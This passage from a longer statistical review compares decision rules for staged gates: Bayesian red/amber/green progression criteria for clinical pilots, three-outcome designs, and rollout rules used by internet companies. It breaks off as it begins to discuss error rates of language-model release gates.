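| 0.07, 0.90, 0.03 | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.232 | 0.11 | Amber: 0.05 |
| 0.18, 0.58, 0.24 | 0.021 | 0.394 | 0.080 | 0.25 | Amber: 0.22 |
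| 0.01, 0.29, 0.70 | 0.151 | 0.539 | 0.002 | 0.16 | Red or green: 0.14 |

The first team cares almost entirely about not losing a good programme. This keeps its false-stop rate to 0.108 but leads to needless rework in nearly a quarter of cases. The third team strongly wants to avoid rework and almost never orders it unnecessarily, but it makes both other errors more often than the second team does. Across these three sets, false stops rise as needless rework falls, although Wilson and colleagues write that the two tend to fall together.

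The last two columns count against the method. In TIGA-CUB, the pilot reduced the expected loss from 0.14 to about 0.08. Here, by their own weights, all three teams would have a lower expected loss if they skipped the pilot and picked a fixed verdict. The margins in the second and third rows are small, but the first row is hard to dismiss. With those weights, the loss from an amber verdict is at most 0.10, even if the truth is red, so always choosing amber beats the rule's 0.11 under any prior.

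The likely cause is the mismatch between the two priors. If the rule used the design prior as its analysis prior, it could not do worse on average than a fixed verdict, because it could always return that verdict. Wilson and colleagues instead used a weakly informative analysis prior, which gives more weight to poor values than the design prior does, and twelve homes provide too little data to correct for this.

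The published false-stop rate of 0.539 also seems to be wrong. A false stop can happen only when the truth is amber or green, and the prior shares put the probability of that at 0.493, so no rule can have a higher false-stop rate. Random error is unlikely to explain the gap, because it is only about 0.016 for a share based on 1,000 draws. The shares and the error rates probably come from slightly different inputs. Wilson and colleagues have published their code and simulated data, so others can check.

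### More homes

To see what a larger pilot would achieve, Wilson and colleagues repeated the simulation with 12 and 18 homes per arm. False stops became less common, while false goes and needless rework hardly changed. They attribute this to the weight of 0.90 on false stops. That explanation fails if the figure's caption is correct, because the caption gives weights of 0.069, 0.116 and 0.815, with the largest on rework.

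Extra homes are also slow to recruit. Forster and colleagues screened 392 homes over 16 months to randomise twelve. At that pace, recruiting 18 homes per arm would take four years.

### The prior on adherence mattered more

Wilson and colleagues then asked whether the team should use more of its existing knowledge when it analyses the pilot. They reanalysed the same simulated data, first using the informative design prior for the three nuisance parameters but keeping vague priors on the four endpoints. The error rates barely changed. They then used the informative prior for adherence as well. For almost all weights, this led to fewer false stops but more false goes and more needless rework. The expected loss was lower in every case.

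Only the homes assigned to the programme provide data on adherence, and each gives a single yes or no. The design prior, Beta(28.8, 3.2), has a mean of 90% and carries as much weight as 32 homes. In the real pilot, three of the five homes assigned to MoveMore met the criterion for delivering it. With only five homes, the choice of prior largely determines the estimated adherence rate, which would be 57% with a flat prior and 86% with the design prior.

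The lower expected loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wilson and colleagues drew the simulated truths from the same design prior. An analyst who starts with the right beliefs will make better decisions on average. A team cannot use the simulation to check whether its confidence in 90% adherence is justified.

The small effect of the nuisance parameters is more surprising, but a rough calculation suggests a reason. With six homes per arm and seven residents followed up in each, the standard error of the efficacy estimate is about 0.24 if the intracluster correlation is 0.05 and about 0.28 if it is 0.10. Both are larger than the average efficacy of 0.2 that the team expects, so the estimate would be too noisy even if the correlation were known more precisely.

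This means that vague priors on the nuisance parameters need not spoil a gate's analysis, but the true values of those parameters can still matter. Both analyses used data simulated with the same range of nuisance values, so the comparison measures only what the analyst gains by knowing that range. If the true values lie outside it, the stated error rates can be badly wrong.

Home size varied much more in REACH than Wilson and colleagues expected. Forster, Godfrey and Green (2021), in *Strategies to enhance routine physical activity in care home residents*, report standard deviations of 4.51 and 5.69 residents in the two arms. The variances are therefore about 20 and 32, roughly 10 and 16 times the expected 2.05. The standard error of the mean home size across twelve homes is 0.4 residents with the expected variance and about 1.5 with the observed variances, while the amber band is only 2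 residents wide.

If the true mean is one resident short of green and the follow-up rate is known, the chance that the pilot's average still lands in the green region rises from about 1% to about 25%. A pilot can reveal an error like this one because anyone can count the residents in each home. The intracluster correlation is much harder to check, and Forster and colleagues considered their estimates of it for physical activity unreliable because there were so few homes and residents.

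### Applying the regions to the real pilot

The actual REACH pilot recruited 153 residents, an average of 12.75 per home, which was green under the original criteria. Under Wilson and colleagues' design prior, the probability of an average that high was less than one in a thousand. By nine months, 26.1% of residents had died or moved away, which made follow-up amber. Delivery of the programme was also amber, at 60%. Forster and colleagues concluded that recruitment was feasible but that delivery and data collection needed work before a definitive trial.

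If we take the estimates at face value, the trade-off regions improve the verdict on the first pair. At 73.9% follow-up, a trial needs 10.9 residents per home to be green, and REACH had almost two more. It seems sensible to let the larger homes make up for a follow-up rate that missed its green threshold by about one percentage point.

The result is worse for the second pair, adherence and efficacy. At 60% adherence, the published formula gives a red verdict unless efficacy is at least 0.63, three times what the team expected. With the exchange rate described in the text, 0.27 would avoid red. The verdict also depends on how adherence is defined. Wilson and colleagues count homes that fully implemented the programme. Forster and colleagues judged that only two of the five did so, and 40% adherence gives a red verdict at any efficacy.

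Forster and colleagues dropped the planned estimate of efficacy, so no one can say whether REACH was above or below either limit. Only 65.6% of residents provided usable activity-monitor data at nine months, and for some measures fewer than four homes per arm had any data to analyse. A Bayesian rule can still produce a decision when an endpoint is missing, but the decision then relies on the prior for that endpoint.

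Leaving efficacy out of the rule altogether would also have a drawback. Wilson and colleagues, in their 2025 work on combining pilots with definitive trials, redesigned a diabetes pilot and found that the usual practice of not testing effectiveness in a pilot can be considerably worse than the best design.

### The method's limits

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the method is demanding to use. A team has to agree on a prior for every unknown, often without data from earlier studies. It must also divide the possible values into three regions, which becomes harder if trade-offs involve more than two endpoints. There are established procedures for eliciting such judgements from experts, but Wilson and colleagues say more research is needed on how to use them for this purpose. The mismatch between text and formula in their own example suggests that even specialists can write down a different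 trade-off from the one they intended.

Computing time is a more tractable problem. It limited them to three sample sizes in REACH, and a proper search for the best one would need many more. They suggest using regression to predict the expected losses from a limited set of simulated trials, so the team need not run a full analysis on each. Another option is to choose the sample size by a rule of thumb and use the simulation only to find its error rates.

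The constant losses are a more fundamental limitation, as they were in TIGA-CUB, because discarding a programme that barely works incurs the same loss as discarding an excellent one. Wilson and colleagues note that more detailed loss functions have rarely been used in practice, perhaps because they are too demanding.

They also do not model what happens after an amber verdict. The regions are based on the assumption that changes could add up to 10 points to adherence, but the simulation does not specify what those changes are, how they depend on the pilot's results or how often they succeed. In one REACH home, the manager leading the programme saw no need for change, and the care staff who did had no authority to act. Better training materials would probably not have solved that. Because the amber share is 0.458, the error rates depend heavily on the assumption that such problems can be fixed.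 Wilson and colleagues returned to the middle verdict in their 2024 paper on three-outcome designs.

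## Pilots with a middle verdict: what "fix it, then proceed" costs

When an AI pilot goes badly, engineers usually patch the system rather than abandon it, so the middle verdict matters more at an AI gate than stop or go. This verdict is common in medicine too. *Determining external randomised pilot trial feasibility in preparation for a definitive trial* (Mellor, Dutton and Hopewell, 2023) surveyed researchers who had published pilot trials. Of the 89 whose pilots had finished, 42 considered a full trial feasible, 38 considered it feasible with changes (most often to the treatment), and four found feasibility unclear. Only 10 of the 42 in these last two groups planned further feasibility work. Any of the others who went on to a full trial would be testing their changes there for the first time.

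In their 2024 paper on three-outcome designs, Wilson and colleagues calculated how many more participants a pilot needs to include this verdict. They start from the earlier adherence example, where 50% is poor, 70% is good and a stop/go pilot needs 53 participants to hold false goes to 5% and false stops to 10%. If the team decides by coin toss when exactly 32 participants adhere, 52 are enough, which they use as their baseline.

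### Deciding after a pause

A three-outcome design works like red, amber and green criteria, with a pause in place of amber. After a pause the team still has to decide, and it may decide wrongly. Wilson and colleagues call the probability of a wrong decision at that point eta (η) and assume that it is the same for poor and good treatments. The error rates are then:

- False go: P(go, if poor) + η × P(pause, if poor)
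- False stop: P(stop, if good) + η × P(pause, if good)

An older three-outcome design from cancer research left out the second term. In this example it appears to need only 42 participants, but that is because it allows up to 10% of poor treatments and 10% of good ones to land in the pause zone and doesn't count the mistakes the team makes there.

Once those mistakes count, the saving depends on how well the team judges. If η is 0.2, meaning the team decides four out of five paused cases correctly, 41 participants are enough. The team stops at 23 adherers or fewer, pauses at 24 to 27 and goes ahead at 28 or more. A poor treatment leads to a pause 16% of the time and a good one 29% of the time. If the team's judgement is no better than a coin toss, the false-go rate rises to 0.094 and the false-stop rate to 0.188, nearly double the intended 0.05 and 0.10.

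Wilson and colleagues recommend assuming the coin toss (η = 0.5), in which case the pause saves no participants. The number of adherers already contains all the pilot's direct evidence about the adherence rate, so discussing it further adds nothing. A related endpoint such as retention might help, but the team would need to know in advance how closely retention and adherence are linked.

A company that is keen to launch may proceed after every pause rather than after half of them. If it does, the 41-person rule lets 17% of poor systems through.

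### Leaving room for discussion

A committee may want a pause zone anyway, so that it can consider other evidence when the result is borderline. For this to work, a treatment with a true rate of 60% has to result in a pause fairly often. Wilson and colleagues allow such a treatment at most a 40% chance of an immediate stop or go, which raises the required sample from 52 to 98.

The binomial formula shows why the extra participants are needed. With 98 people, the pause zone runs from 56 to 64 adherers. In a smaller pilot, a zone that wide would also include many poor and good treatments, and deciding those by coin toss would be wrong half the time. Results vary less in a larger sample, so most poor treatments fall below the zone and most good ones land above it.

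Few pilots are this large. Montgomery (2025), in *Sample size justification in feasibility studies*, cites a review of 761 British pilot and feasibility studies with a median of 60 participants across two arms, which leaves about 30 people to provide data on adherence. Wilson and colleagues work out what a pause zone does to the error rates at that size:

| Rule with 30 participants | False go | False stop | Immediate verdict at a true rate of 60% |
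|---|---|---|---|
| Go at 18 or more, otherwise stop | 18% | 8% | 100% |
| Stop at 15 or fewer, go at 21 or more, otherwise pause | 22% | 21% | 35% |

The pause zone raises both error rates, more than doubling false stops. There is still a case for planning it explicitly. Shan (2025) points out in *A time-to-event three-outcome design for randomized phase II cancer trials* that small trials sometimes end in a grey zone whether or not anyone planned for one, and that a three-outcome design makes researchers consider beforehand how likely this is.

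### Why a better fix needs a larger pilot

So far the pause has led only to a discussion. If it leads to a fix, the team also needs to know how much the fix will help. Wilson and colleagues call this effect tau (τ). If the team applies the fix, a treatment with adherence *ρ* in the pilot will have adherence *ρ* + τ in the main trial. A false go now means proceeding when adherence in the main trial will be 50% or lower, and a false stop means not proceeding when it would have been 70% or higher.

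With η at 0.5, the required sample grows quickly:

| Effect of the fix | Lowest pilot rate that the fix could raise to 70% | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 52 |
| 5 points | 65% | 71 |
| Between 0 and 5 points | 65% | 93 |
| 10 points | 60% | 158 |
| 12.5 points | 57.5% | 275 |
| Between 10 and 15 points | 55% | 620 |

A more powerful fix requires a larger pilot because it makes weaker treatments worth keeping, and these are harder to tell from poor ones. If the fix adds 12.5 points, a treatment at 57.5% would reach 70%, so the team may drop it at most 10% of the time. The coin toss drops half of the treatments that land in the pause zone, so a treatment at 57.5% can land there at most 20% of the time and must get an immediate go at least 80% of the time. A treatment at 50% may get an immediate go at most 5% of the time. Distinguishing 57.5% from 50% within these limits takes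 about 275 people.

A fix that adds between 10 and 15 points might rescue a treatment at 55%, so the pilot has to distinguish 55% from 50%. That gap is half as wide as the one for a fix known to add exactly 10 points, so the pilot needs about four times as many participants, 620 instead of 158. Most of the increase comes from the top of the range, since a pilot of a fix known to add exactly 15 points would need almost as many. The bottom of the range also matters because a weak fix may leave a paused treatment below 50%, which is why the pilot needs 93 participants for a fix that adds 0 to 5 points and 71 for one known to add exactly 5.

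The 2024 design protects fixable treatments from being dropped but does little to ensure that anyone fixes them. The 275-person pilot meets its error limits by sending at least 80% of the treatments at 57.5% straight to the main trial without the fix. Under the 2024 definitions this is not an error, because 57.5% is above the poor rate and the trial goes ahead. The 2021 loss table counts the same decision as both a false go and a false stop.

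With better judgement after the pause, represented by an η of 0.2, the same calculation gives roughly 125 participants instead of 275. Wilson and colleagues accept that a team might lower η by learning something about the fix during the pilot, but uncertainty about the original adherence rate limits how far η can fall.

### A patched model needs its own pilot

All these figures assume the team knew before the pilot began what the fix would be and roughly what it would do. AI patches rarely meet that condition, because engineers write them to fix faults that the pilot revealed. For unforeseen changes like these, Wilson and colleagues suggest a second pilot to check that the fix works. Wilson, Walwyn and colleagues (2019), in *A hypothesis test of feasibility for external pilot trials*, give the team two options. It can pilot the modified version, or it can go straight to the main trial and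 admit that the original error rates no longer apply.

The expected-loss rule has the same gap, because the 2021 loss table of Wilson and colleagues in effect assumes that the fix always works. In the earlier example with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, amber had an expected loss of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for red. Suppose instead that a failed fix carries the same loss as proceeding with no fix, which is 0.8. Amber then beats red only if the fix has more than a 90% chance of working. Few engineers could honestly promise that for a patch they have not yet tried on users.

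A second pilot also needs fewer people than the figure of 275 suggests. Suppose the team fixes a treatment that fails its first pilot, runs a second pilot, and gives up if it fails again. Each pilot has 65 participants, and the treatment passes if at least 41 of them adhere. A poor treatment passes any one pilot 2.3% of the time, so if the fix does nothing, its chance of passing either pilot is below 5%. If the fix raises adherence to 70%, the treatment passes the second pilot 91% of the time. The two pilots need at most 130 people in total, and the team doesn't have to predict what the fix will do.

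In medicine, the main drawback of this plan is that a second external pilot can delay the main trial considerably. AI rollouts move much faster, so the argument for a second pilot is stronger there. Developers of driverless cars face a similar question when they change a vehicle after collecting test miles. The argument for a second pilot doesn't apply to a rollback to a version that has already passed the same gate, because the team already has data on that version.

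The second pilot needs fresh cases. Engineers have tuned the patch to the failures they saw, so its success on those failures is weak evidence of how it will do on others. Comparing the two pilots can also mislead, because a system that failed its first pilot partly through bad luck will tend to do better in the second even if the patch is useless.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a poor system passes. Suppose a gate passes poor systems 5% of the time, and a company pilots a poor system up to five times, patching it between attempts. Even if none of the patches help, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. To state its error rate in advance, the company therefore has to limit the number of attempts or make the threshold stricter to allow for them.

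### Guidelines or rules

Mellor and colleagues, in their 2023 recommendations, want more flexibility than any of these designs allows. They advise teams to weigh the criteria together, listen to the staff who delivered the treatment and consider outside events, because criteria fixed in advance cannot account for unforeseen problems. If the design changes partway through, the team may redefine its criteria, as long as it reports the change and the reasons.

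The case for flexibility draws on interviews with 35 people involved in pilots, reported in *How are progression decisions made following external randomised pilot trials?* (Mellor, Dutton and colleagues, 2022). One senior researcher called the use of criteria more of "an art than a science". A chief investigator learned from qualitative research that the treatment was "obviously not quite right", a problem the criteria had missed. A trial manager had seen that a project could meet all its criteria and still not be worth continuing.

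A formal rule can easily accommodate the last two cases, because in both the extra evidence counts against going ahead. If the committee may change a go to a stop or a fix, but never the reverse, the false-go rate cannot exceed the published figure. The false-stop rate may rise, and the company should say so. At an AI gate, this would let reviewers hold back a model that passed every endpoint but failed in a way that no endpoint measured.

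Overriding a stop raises the false-go rate. The protocol for *A behaviour change intervention promoting physical activity following dysvascular amputation* follows Mellor and colleagues' advice. Under its stop column, the team should consider whether the trial can proceed with changes, which is effectively an amber verdict. If a committee proceeds with one in ten of the poor treatments that its rule would have stopped, a false-go rate of 5% becomes 14.5%.

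The interviews also contain arguments for strictness. Some participants said that a successful pilot helps an investigator's career, which tempts investigators to set loose criteria. Most of the statisticians opposed changing criteria during a pilot, and one preferred to abandon them openly and explain why. One chief investigator wanted a column beside the red, amber and green thresholds for what the team would do in each case, but found that funding applications left little room for it. That column would be a good place to state the planned fix and its expected effect. In *Recruitment for a digitally based follow-up program*, by contrast, an "amend" result leads only to further discussion in the project group.

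Another option is to divide the amber zone with a statistical rule. Lewis, Bromley and colleagues (2021), in *Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs*, argue that even small pilots can formally test feasibility outcomes, because the differences that matter may be large. Their method tests whether the true rate is above the red limit. The protocol for *Reducing the urge to be physically active in patients with anorexia nervosa* explains that the test's critical value splits amber into major and minor amendments. Researchers already use the method to choose sample sizes. *An open-label, clinical feasibility study of the efficacy of Remdesivir for Long-COVID* calculates a sample size of 72 from a red limit of 70%, a green limit of 85%, 90% power and 5% significance. The test helps researchers judge how serious a problem is, but not whether the amendment will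 solve it.

Although Wilson and colleagues give error rates, they acknowledged in 2019 that researchers rarely follow a test result rigidly when making the final decision. In 2024 they called the lower threshold "somewhat arbitrary" where unforeseen fixes are possible, because it could force a team to abandon a treatment it has just learned how to repair. They still see a use for the upper threshold, which identifies treatments good enough to proceed unchanged.

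This suggests a workable compromise for AI gates, in which the threshold for going ahead is binding but a red result is a guideline that allows the company to repair the system and pilot it again. Reviewers can discuss a failed pilot as freely as Mellor and colleagues would like, but the repaired system must pass a new pilot before it reaches the next stage, within the number of attempts the company fixed at the start.

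## Phased software releases at internet companies

Internet companies have run staged releases for years, and some have written down how much risk they accept at each gate. They usually use A/B tests, randomised trials in which some users get a new version of a product and the rest keep the old one. The company compares the two groups on metrics such as minutes of listening or the share of users whose app crashes. In a phased release, it repeats the comparison as it gives the new version to more users.

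Spotify's *phased rollout* describes phased release as the company's standard way to ship changes. A small wording change might go from 5% of users to 50% and then to everyone within three days, while a major redesign might start at 1%. Spotify prefers fixed stages because a continuous increase can keep going without anyone deciding that it should.

### A budget for harm

Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, calculate how many users a company can include in the next stage. The company first chooses a harm budget *B*, the largest total loss it will tolerate during the release, and a small probability *δ* of exceeding it. The loss from one user is the difference between the metric under the old version and the metric under the new one. No one can observe both for the same person, so the company estimates the difference from the users who kept the old version. The requirement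 is:

P(total loss over all stages ≥ *B*) ≤ *δ*

Li and colleagues prove that the company can divide *δ* among the stages. If *δ* is 5% and there are ten equal stages, each stage is allowed about a 0.5% chance of breaking the budget if no earlier stage has broken it.

To find the size of a stage, they assume that users' outcomes follow a normal distribution and put a normal prior on the average outcome under each version. If the two priors have the same mean, the first stage can include *m* users as long as:

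*m*² × (*v*₀ + *v*₁) + *m* × (*s*₀ + *s*₁) ≤ (*B* / *z*)²

Here *v*₀ and *v*₁ are the prior variances of the two averages, *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the variances between users, and *z* is the number of standard deviations that matches the stage's share of *δ*. Variation between users enters in proportion to *m* because it partly cancels in a large group, while an error about the true average enters in proportion to *m*² because it affects every user in the same direction. In later stages the company uses the posterior instead of the prior and solves a similar quadratic. It never gives the new version to more than half the users, because an even split allows the most precise comparison.

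In one of their simulated settings, each stage has 500 users, the prior variances are 100 and the variances between users are 10. With a budget of 500 units, a *δ* of 5% and ten stages, *z* is 2.57 and the first stage can include 13 users. The size of the second stage depends on how those 13 fare compared with the control group:

| Average result of the first 13 users | Users who get the new version in stage two |
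|---|---|
| 1 unit better | 250 (the maximum) |
| No difference | 206 |
| 1 unit worse | About 140 |

Even when the new version looks harmful, the second stage is more than ten times as large as the first. The expected total loss is then only about 150 units, well within the budget. The budget limits the damage a company does while it learns about a release, but it isn't a test of whether the release is good. A company that relied on the budget alone could keep exposing users to a version it already believed was worse.

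The company can also save part of the budget for later stages, which helps if engineers expect to improve the product during the release. Li and colleagues simulated a release that was harmful at first and improved at every stage. Saving some of the budget let the company expand the release faster once it became beneficial.

The conference version of the paper, *Balance Risk and Reward*, tests the guarantee on 5,000 simulated releases in each of five settings. With a 5% tolerance, 1.2% to 1.5% of releases exceeded the budget in four of the settings, including one with yes/no outcomes and one with frequent extreme values. In the fifth setting, the new version got worse by one unit at every stage, and 18.3% of releases exceeded the budget. The method sizes each stage from earlier results, so it exposes too many users when the new version's effect keeps getting worse.

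The paper describes the new version as better than the old one in the first four settings, which is probably a sign error. In the distributions printed for two of those settings, the new version is one unit worse, and a release that was one unit better would almost never lose 500 units. If the sign is wrong, the results are more useful than the description suggests, because they show that the budget holds for a steadily harmful release.

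The fifth setting matters more for AI rollouts because engineers may change the model between stages. Li and colleagues require the effect to stay roughly constant or improve. A patch that makes the model worse violates this condition, and no one will know until the next stage has begun.

They also examined a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, with roughly 76 to 108 million users in each stage. They had only the averages and variances for each stage, so they simulated individual users, with the population scaled down by a factor of 10,000. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their schedule without a stated budget, but it roughly matched the schedule for a budget of 1,500 units, with 400 available in the first four stages and a 1% tolerance. A company could use the same approach to find out how much risk its past releases implied, although more than one combination of budget and tolerance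 may fit.

The LinkedIn figures also show how much easier it is to measure common outcomes in a large population. In the first stage, the metric averaged 0.3648 under the old version and 0.3659 under the new one, a difference of 0.0011. With 54 million users in each group, the standard error would be about 0.0003, small enough to detect that difference. With 30 people in each group, as in TIGA-CUB, it would be 0.37, more than 300 times the difference.

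### When every guardrail must pass

Most releases affect several metrics, so a company needs a rule for combining them. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule that Spotify uses. It has four types of metric:

- Success metrics are the ones the change should improve, and at least one must show a significant improvement.
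- Guardrail metrics may get slightly worse, but each must pass a test showing that any decline is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.
- Deterioration metrics must not show a significant decline. Spotify also checks all success and guardrail metrics in this way.
- Quality metrics check that the experiment itself worked, for example that the groups have the planned sizes.

In one of their examples, a change is meant to increase music listening. Podcast listening is the guardrail metric, and the share of users who experience a crash is an additional deterioration metric.

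Companies that test many metrics usually make each test stricter, because more tests mean more chances of a false positive. Spotify does this for success metrics, where one false positive is enough to make a release look successful. With five success metrics and a 5% limit on the overall chance of a false positive, each test uses a 1% significance level.

The guardrails don't need this correction. Suppose a change reduces podcast listening by the full margin, and the podcast test wrongly passes such a change 5% of the time. The change is released only if it also passes every other guardrail test. Those extra tests can't make a wrong release more likely, so the false-go rate stays at or below 5% however many guardrails there are.

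The problem, as in pilots with several progression criteria, is that harmless changes fail too often. If ten independent guardrail tests each have 80% power, a harmless change passes all ten only 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the permitted false-stop rate among the tests. For a rule with guardrails only, a 5% significance level and an overall power of at least 80%, the cost is:

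| Guardrails | Chance of passing all at 80% power each | Power each test needs | Users needed, relative to one guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 33% | 96% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 11% | 98% | 2.2 |

If the rule also requires a success metric to improve, the company divides the false-stop rate by the number of guardrails plus one. Deterioration and quality tests require a further correction because they add ways for a good change to fail by chance.

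Schultzberg and colleagues tested Spotify's rule in 100,000 simulated experiments per setting, with five success metrics, five guardrails and four other metrics. When all the metrics were independent, the rule released a good change 26% of the time with no corrections, 32% with only the usual false-positive correction, and 86% with the full design. When the metrics were almost perfectly correlated, the full design released the change 95% of the time, so the experiment was larger than it needed to be.

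TIGA-CUB could not practically set a strict limit on false goes, because that would have stopped almost every trial. Spotify can limit the false-go rate for a change that fails on a single metric because it can easily double the number of users. An AI company with a pilot of a few hundred people could use Spotify's rule, but it would probably have too little data to give good systems a reasonable chance of passing.

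Schultzberg and colleagues also report that teams hesitate to make a metric a guardrail if it would require too many users. The metric can then become a deterioration metric, which a change passes unless the data show a significant decline. Noisy or rare outcomes seldom show a significant decline, so the harms that are hardest to measure may get the weakest test. They acknowledge that the absence of a significant decline is not evidence that a metric is safe, but they accept the weaker test because it spares teams from setting a margin for every metric.

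### Launching when the expected loss is lower

In *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach*, Ng and Imbens (2026) propose a rule for trading off a small decline in one metric against a large gain in another, which a guardrail does not allow. They developed it for experiments in Amazon's supply chain, where a new policy might raise revenue but require more investment in inventory.

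Each metric *j* has an unknown true effect *w*ⱼ and a weight *λ*ⱼ that reflects its value to the business. With *c*₁ as the cost of launching and *c*₀ as the cost of rolling back, the losses are:

- Launch: −Σ*λ*ⱼ*w*ⱼ + *c*₁
- Roll back: Σ*λ*ⱼ*w*ⱼ + *c*₀

The company launches if launching has the lower expected loss. Because the loss is linear, the decision depends only on the posterior mean of each effect. If the two costs are equal, the company launches whenever the weighted sum of the expected effects is positive, however uncertain they are.

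The formula is wrong when launching and rolling back have different costs, because it counts the policy's benefit twice, once as a gain from launching and once as a loss from rolling back. Suppose a policy is worth $600,000 but costs $1 million to launch and nothing to roll back. The formula gives a loss of $400,000 for launching and $600,000 for rolling back, so picking the smaller loss leads to a launch that loses money. Leaving the benefit out of the loss from rolling back fixes this. The paper's illustrations are unaffected because they use equal costs.

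Ng and Imbens compare their approach with the significance tests that Amazon's supply chain teams traditionally used. They build the prior from earlier experiments, which pulls extreme estimates towards the results of similar policies. In more than 70 real experiments, using this prior increased the rate of statistically significant results by 38%. They also shuffled the group labels in 20 experiments so that the true effect was zero. On one metric, the prior reduced the mean squared error from 16,800 to 20.

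This is good evidence that the prior makes estimates less noisy, but weaker evidence that it leads to better launch decisions. More significant results are not necessarily more correct, and a prior centred near zero has an obvious advantage when every true effect is zero. Ng and Imbens do not report how often their rule launches a harmful policy or rejects a good one.

The chance of launching a policy that does nothing is easy to calculate. With a vague prior and equal costs, it is 50%, because the policy launches whenever its estimated effect is positive. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, found the same rate for a related rule that stops the test once the expected loss is small and ships whichever version is ahead. This rate is sensible if shipping a useless change costs nothing. In their simulations, however, a rule that required some evidence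 of benefit did better once each launch cost about 2% of a typical real effect. Most launches do have a cost, because new features have to be maintained.

The weights are also hard to choose. Ng and Imbens consider asking business leaders, who may disagree, or inferring the weights from past decisions, which may be inconsistent or bad. A company could also use an economic model to predict each metric's long-term value, but the model's accuracy is often impossible to check.

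### A closer relative of red, amber and green

*Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta, proposes a rule that looks more like the clinical one. The paper studies changes such as software migrations, which should not alter users' experience. Many companies approve such a change if the confidence interval for its effect includes zero. This favors small experiments, because they produce wide intervals, which almost always include zero.

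Alcain and colleagues calculate the expected harm instead, counting a decline as a loss and an improvement as zero. If the estimated effect is *m* with standard error *s*, and the prior is flat, the expected harm is:

*s* × φ(*m*/*s*) − *m* × Φ(−*m*/*s*)

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the cumulative probability. Their rule blocks a change if the expected harm exceeds 1% of the metric, sends it to reviewers if the harm is between 0.3% and 1%, and otherwise launches it. If the estimate is exactly zero, a standard error of 0.5% gives an expected harm of 0.2%, so the change launches. A standard error of 1% gives an expected harm of 0.4%, so the change goes to reviewers, and a standard error of 3% gives 1.2%, so the change is blocked.

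The company can calculate the error rates in advance:

| Standard error | True effect | Launch | Review | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 41% | 40% | 18% |
| 1% | 2% decline | 1% | 12% | 86% |
| 0.5% | None | 64% | 34% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 2% decline | Under 1% | 2% | 98% |

Halving the standard error takes about four times as many users. The final error rates depend on how well the reviewers decide, as with a pause in a clinical pilot.

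The evidence that the rule works in practice is thin. Alcain and colleagues chose the 1% threshold to match the decisions of experts, who had launched 14 of 17 past experiments and blocked the other three. When they left out each experiment in turn and predicted the experts' decision on it from the rest, they got all 14 launches right but only two of the three blocks. A simpler rule based on the probability of any decline did equally well.

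### Losses, budgets and the chance to undo

In the clinical loss table for TIGA-CUB, every false go has the same loss, however bad the trial turns out to be. The Amazon and Meta rules make the loss grow with the harm, which can change the launch decision. Suppose one release has a 60% chance of making each user 1 unit better off and a 40% chance of making each user 1 unit worse off. A second has a 90% chance of the same gain and a 10% chance of a loss of 10 units. If every wrong decision had the same loss, a company would launch both and consider the second one safer. With a linear loss, it would launch only the first, which has an expected gain of 0.2 units per user, while the second has an expected loss of 0.1.

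A linear loss also removes the clinical table's sudden jump at the threshold, but it requires the company to put every harm and every benefit on the same scale. With enough users, a slight gain in convenience can then outweigh a serious injury. Spotify's rule prevents this, because no gain in a success metric can compensate for a failed guardrail.

A 5% tolerance on the harm budget means that the company expects at most 5% of its releases to exceed the budget, averaged over the prior. The company could meet that target and still launch many bad releases, as long as each did little damage during the test. A clinical false-go rate, by contrast, measures how often an unfit trial proceeds, regardless of how much harm it does.

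Both differences partly reflect how easily each decision can be undone. A funder that wrongly approves a main trial may not find out for years, whereas a software company can restore the old version at the next gate. The company can therefore reasonably expand a doubtful release cautiously and keep measuring. A false stop also does less harm, since engineers can revise the change and try again. Alcain and colleagues warn that teams may keep submitting variants until one passes by luck, as with the repeatedly patched AI system in the previous section.

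An AI company can also withdraw a model, but withdrawal does not undo what the model has already done. This hardly matters when users lose a few minutes of listening, but it does when a user has acted on dangerous medical advice. When harm is this serious, the company has to count the damage done during the stages as a loss caused by testing.

### Rare and delayed harm

The harm budget relies on early users' results to estimate how much outcomes vary. This fails when a harm is rare and severe, because the release looks safe until the harm occurs. Suppose that in the earlier simulated release, which had a budget of 500 units, the new version makes no difference to most users but causes a loss of 1,000 units for one in 10,000. About 2,000 users would get the new version over ten stages, and the chance that at least one suffers this loss is about 18%. One such loss would normally exhaust the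 budget, and the company had set its tolerance for that at 5%.

Alcain and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness. The expected harm they calculate depends on the lower tail of the posterior, so it is sensitive to extreme effects to which a normal distribution assigns too little probability. The average effect may be close to normal when millions of users each contribute a little, but not when a handful of cases account for most of the harm.

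Delayed harm causes a different problem, because the company can only count harm it has already seen. Ng and Imbens note that a change in how Amazon buys inventory takes weeks to affect revenue. If a harm takes three weeks to appear and the company moves from 5% of users to everyone in three days, every user has the new version before the first case appears. Longer stages would help only if the company knew roughly how long the harm takes to appear.

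The company must also measure the right outcomes. OpenAI's A/B tests of its April 2025 GPT-4o update looked favourable, yet it withdrew the update within days. Testing on more users would have made the results more precise, but the tests would still have lacked the relevant outcome measure.

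## Two language-model release gates whose error rates were calculated

Teams that set thresholds for releasing a language model seldom publish how often those thresholds lead to wrong decisions. Two papers from October 2026 calculate these error rates. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated test results to calculate them for a gate that an IT consulting firm applies to its clients' question-answering systems. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) uses a mathematical model to calculate them and to work out how many tests out of a fixed set a language model should have to pass. Neither paper follows real systems after release.

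### A posterior for each category of question

The consulting firm's clients have systems that look up passages in company documents and use a language model to answer from them (retrieval-augmented generation). When engineers change such a system, the client wants to know whether the new version is worse. The firm usually has between a few dozen and a few hundred test questions, in categories of unequal size.

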